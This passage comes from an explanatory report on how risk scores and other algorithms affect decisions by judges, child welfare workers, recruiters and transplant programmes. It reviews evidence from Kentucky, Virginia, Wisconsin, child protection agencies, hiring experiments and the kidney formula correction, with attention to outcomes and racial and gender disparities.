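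Political cover is better supported as an explanation of why the recommendation had any effect. Albright examined misdemeanour defendants with no risk factors, such as earlier convictions. Judges could already see that these defendants were low-risk, and set no money bail for 66% of them, but the recommendation still raised that rate by 14 to 15 percentage points. A judge who follows official advice can share the blame if a released defendant commits a crime. Albright first estimated that the recommendation increased lenient bail by about 50% for defendants close to the cut-off between moderate and high risk, but has since revised the estimate to between 30 and 40%.

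Under the law, Black defendants did better than before but fell behind white defendants with the same scores, so whether bail became more equitable depends on which comparison is used. This result is the reverse of levelling down, in which a gap closes but nobody gains.

Kentucky has also tried automatically releasing people arrested for low-level offences, without asking a judge. *No Money Bail, No Problems* (Albright, 2025) found that the programme cut the total hours these people spent in detention by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and new arrests rose by 0.7 points, which could be chance. The people in the programme faced less serious charges than many of those in the 2011 study, so the two effects aren't directly comparable. Still, because release is automatic, judges can't apply the rule in some counties and ignore it in others.

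### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's courts began using a risk score for sentencing in the early 2000s. For people convicted of nonviolent felonies, a low score led to a recommendation of *diversion*, a sentence without jail or prison. The state hoped to lock up fewer people without increasing crime. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants who were eligible for a score with those who were not, before and after courts adopted the score.

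The score influenced judges. Defendants just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of the people the system recommended for diversion, and the overall incarceration rate did not change. Stevenson and Doleac infer that judges treated the absence of a recommendation as a reason to be harsher, so longer sentences for some defendants offset the leniency towards others. There was also no robust evidence that reoffending fell. In the main estimate, the share of people convicted of a new felony within three years rose by about 1 percentage point.

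The table shows how the chance of being locked up changed for two groups relative to other defendants. The last column is a simulation.

| | All judges | Judges most responsive to the score | If judges had followed every recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | No change detected | +4 points | +3.7 points |
| Defendants under 23 | +4 points | Similar to all judges | +15 points |

The results for race are uncertain. The statewide estimate does not rule out a relative increase of up to 12% in the length of Black defendants' sentences. Among the most responsive judges, the 4-point rise in incarceration was only marginally significant, but the roughly 17% increase in the length of Black defendants' sentences relative to those of white defendants was significant. The simulated increase of 3.7 points disappeared when following the recommendations was defined differently, so that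 some people got short jail terms instead of no jail.

Judges' discretion disadvantaged Black defendants but helped young ones. Among defendants who were not recommended for diversion, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to divert Black defendants than white defendants with similar scores. But they were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert people under 23 than older people with the same scores, which prevented most of the increase the algorithm would have caused.

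Young people do reoffend more often, as the algorithm predicted, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because young people are less mature and many will grow out of crime. A study that judged sentences only by how well they prevented crime would count this leniency as an error. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that earlier research, including the simulated bail decisions by Kleinberg and colleagues, may have overestimated judges' mistakes for this reason. In the published version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence to the algorithm would have reduced incarceration but led to longer sentences for the young.

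Virginia also scored people convicted of sex offences, but the result was the opposite of what the state intended. A high score allowed judges to give longer sentences, and the system never recommended shorter ones, yet the incarceration rate fell by 5 percentage points and sentences became about 24% shorter. Several judges told the researchers that a low score protected them if someone they had treated leniently reoffended. Albright proposed the same explanation for Kentucky.

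The score's influence declined after the first two years. In one survey, only half of Virginia's judges said they always or almost always considered it, and one remarked, "I also don't go to psychics". *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) cites a series of interview studies that also found that court staff have mixed opinions of risk scores and that some use them much more than others. A study that covers only a tool's first months can therefore overestimate its lasting effect, whether good or bad.

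### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The studies in Kentucky and Virginia had to estimate what judges would have done without the new system. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, avoided this problem with a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. They believe it was the first real-world trial of how a risk score affects judges' decisions.

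The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses criminal history and age, but not race or gender, to predict whether a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. Court staff calculated the scores for every case, but the judge received them, along with a recommendation, only if the case number ended in an even digit. Only one clerk knew which numbers were coming next, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group.

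The first results cover 1,891 defendants. The table shows how many could get out by signing a promise to return to court, known as a signature bond, instead of paying.

| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| White defendants | 76.6% | 75.0% |
| Non-white defendants | 72.7% | 73.7% |
| Women | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Men | 73.6% | 71.8% |
| Everyone | 74.8% | 74.4% |

The PSA hardly changed the overall rate or how many people missed court or committed new crimes. Imai and colleagues conclude that it had no substantial effect on racial differences but appears to have widened the gap between women and men. The judge seemed to become more lenient towards women whatever their risk, and stricter towards men the system rated as risky.

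These changes in the gaps could all be due to chance. The racial gap fell from 3.9 to 1.3 points, but the margin of error on that change is about 8 points in either direction, by a rough calculation from the raw numbers. The gender gap grew from 5.5 to 12 points, with a margin of about 9. So although the trial is good evidence that the PSA did not transform bail in the county, it is weak evidence that the PSA had no effect on racial disparities.

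Measuring a change in a gap takes far more cases than measuring a change in an overall rate, because each of the four rates in the comparison has its own random error. With data like these, a trial would need about 27,000 defendants, roughly 14 times as many as in the first results, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point change in the racial gap. The need for such large samples helps explain why researchers often can't tell from even well-designed studies whether a tool made decisions more equitable.

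The researchers also used a measure called *principal fairness*, which compares people whom a decision would affect in the same way. For example, it would compare white and non-white defendants who would return to court on a signature bond, instead of all defendants with the same score. Each defendant gets only one decision, so the researchers can't observe how other decisions would have affected that person and have to estimate it under further assumptions. A related analysis suggested that the PSA's recommendations were too severe unless a community considers new crimes very harmful. If so, decisions would not necessarily improve if judges followed the PSA more closely.

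*Triage Score* (2026) uses a newer randomised trial of the PSA in Utah to compare judges alone, judges with the score and the score alone. The researchers have all the information the judges saw, including police affidavits describing the arrest, which should make it easier to tell whether a judge who departed from the score had a reason to.

### Good and bad overrides

Judges sometimes know things that an algorithm doesn't, so overriding its recommendation can correct an error as well as introduce one. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tried to work out which happens more often. They studied 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, where every judge saw an algorithm's recommendation. The judges overrode it in 12% of cases where it recommended release and 54% of cases where it recommended detention.

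The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested again had the court instead released the 85% with the lowest scores. To estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, they extrapolated from judges who released nearly everyone, much as Arnold, Dobbie and Hull did in New York.

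About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, and nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had chosen at random whom to release.

Among released defendants, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if the court had released everyone, which suggests that the jailed defendants were less risky than the released ones. Releasing everyone would still have increased total misconduct, from about 13 to nearly 15 of every 100 cases, because the court had released only 83% of defendants.

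The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm and tended to produce smaller racial gaps between defendants with the same potential for misconduct. About a third of all judges had smaller gaps than the algorithm would have. Skilled and unskilled judges overrode the algorithm equally often and for defendants with similar records, so a court could not identify the skilled judges by counting overrides.

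The skilled judges differed from the less skilled ones in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the skilled judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants just after another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. This looks like availability bias, since one vivid case affected decisions about unrelated people.

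These results support restricting overrides for most judges in this city, at least if the only goal is to prevent misconduct. The researchers got similar results for several other goals, but they could not measure everything a judge might reasonably care about. Judges who do worse than the algorithm may also still do better with it than without it. The study doesn't show whether introducing the algorithm made bail fairer, because the judges had it in every case.

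### Child protection

When someone reports suspected child abuse, a child welfare worker decides whether to investigate. Some American agencies give these workers a risk score based on public records, such as earlier contact with the agency or the courts. Poor families and Black families tend to have more of these records, so critics feared that the scores would lead to more investigations of these families.

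*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) studied four years of decisions at one agency. If the agency had relied on the score alone, the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children would have been more than twice as large. In interviews, the workers said they considered the whole situation and adjusted for what the score could not account for. For example, they could discount a long record if the new allegation was minor.

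This is the same kind of comparison as in Angelova and colleagues' study of overrides. It shows that people's decisions were less unequal than the algorithm's would have been, but not that the gap was smaller than before the agency had the algorithm. A smaller gap in investigations is also not necessarily fairer to the children, because an agency could close the gap by missing abuse in one group.

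Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial in which child protection workers saw a risk score for some children and not for others. Children whose workers saw the score were less likely to be hurt later, and racial disparities in contact with the agency narrowed. This is unusually strong evidence because the trial measured what happened to the children as well as what the workers decided. The results contrast with those from the courts, where judges made little or no measurable progress in reducing either harm or racial disparities.

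One possible explanation is that child welfare workers and the designers of the score both want to find children in danger, while judges have goals that the risk score leaves out. Workers may also be good at noticing when a score is wrong. At one hotline, a technical fault caused the tool to display incorrect scores for some children, and workers were less likely to follow those scores. But a single successful trial can't show that scores will have the same effect in agencies with different workers, different records or a worse model.

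### Hiring

Employers have much less evidence of this kind. One promising idea deals with the problem of selective labels, which keeps a company from learning about the kinds of applicants it doesn't hire. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, built a model that adds a bonus for uncertainty:

score = estimated chance of success + bonus × uncertainty of the estimate

Suppose an applicant with a familiar background has an estimated 30% chance of success, give or take 2 points, and one with an unusual background has a 27% chance, give or take 8. If the bonus adds each margin of uncertainty to the estimate, they score 32 and 35, and the second gets the interview. Whatever the outcome, the company learns more about applicants with that background, so the bonus for the next one shrinks.

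The researchers tested the model on past applications to a large American company. Compared with the company's recruiters, it picked people who were more likely to be hired after an interview, and more of them were Black or Hispanic. A conventional model also improved the hiring rate but picked far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. The usual trade-off between quality and diversity may therefore come partly from how developers design a model. But these results were calculated from old records, and in practice recruiters who distrust unfamiliar candidates could override the recommendations that make the model different. The test also measured success by whether the company made an offer, which is a human judgment and may be biased.

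In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) report a field experiment with about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned each applicant to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI agent got more job offers than those interviewed by humans, and more of them started work and were still there a month later. They were also less likely to report gender discrimination.

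This evidence comes from real jobs, but the result on gender concerns how applicants felt they were treated. To know whether hiring became more equitable, an employer would have to compare the gap in offers between men and women after each kind of interview. The AI agent gathered information but made no recommendations, leaving the judgment to a person, so it may have avoided some of the problems with overrides. Bias could still enter through the questions it asked or how well it understood different accents.

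### Waiting for a kidney

A correction to one medical formula directly affected who was eligible for treatment. Doctors estimate kidney function from a blood test. A standard formula from 2009 multiplied the estimate by about 1.16 if the patient was Black, which made the patient's kidneys look healthier. In the United States, patients can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their estimate falls to 20 or below. A Black patient whose estimate would have been 18 without the adjustment had an estimate of 20.9 with it, and had to get sicker before the waiting time could start.

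Researchers published a formula without race in 2021. The US transplant network banned race from these calculations in July 2022. From January 2023, it required hospitals to find Black patients on the waiting list who should have qualified earlier and to correct their waiting times. The Associated Press (2024) reports in *A biased test kept thousands of Black people from getting a kidney transplant* that more than 14,000 patients had gained an average of about two years of waiting time by March 2024. More than 2,800 of them had since received a transplant.

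The formula is arithmetic, not a learned model, but few corrections to any decision tool have such clear results for the people they were meant to help. No one had to persuade doctors to follow a recommendation, because the new dates counted automatically once a hospital submitted them. By contrast, the corrected label for the cost algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was tested only on patient records.

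Some of the 2,800 patients who received transplants would have received a kidney anyway, perhaps a little later, so that number doesn't measure the correction's effect. The correction also didn't increase the supply of kidneys, so when one patient moved up the list, others waited longer. That is a reason to measure the whole change in who gets transplants, but not an objection to the correction, since the old formula had put Black patients further back than they should have been. The correction came too late for people who had died or become too ill for surgery, and it could not help those whose doctors had never referred them for a transplant.

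### When people and AI do better together

Employers and governments often keep a person in charge in the hope that people and AI systems will correct each other's mistakes. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of more than 100 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. For example, if a doctor is right 70% of the time and a model 90%, the doctor with the model might be right 80% of the time.

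Combining people with an AI system tended to improve results when the people were better at the task, and to worsen them when the AI system was better. This is probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the system's advice. It fits the results from the bail courts, where most judges made the algorithm's decisions worse and a skilled minority improved them. Combining the two also typically worsened results when the task was to choose between options, as judges, recruiters and welfare workers do in most of their decisions.

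The meta-analysis measured overall performance, which can improve while a gap between groups grows. Experiments on assisted decisions rarely report results for each group. Of the laboratory studies of warnings, training, forcing designs and explanations described earlier, only the one by Daish and colleagues measured gaps between groups. Researchers who already record whose case each participant judged could publish results for each group with very little extra work, although most experiments would be too small to detect anything but a large change.
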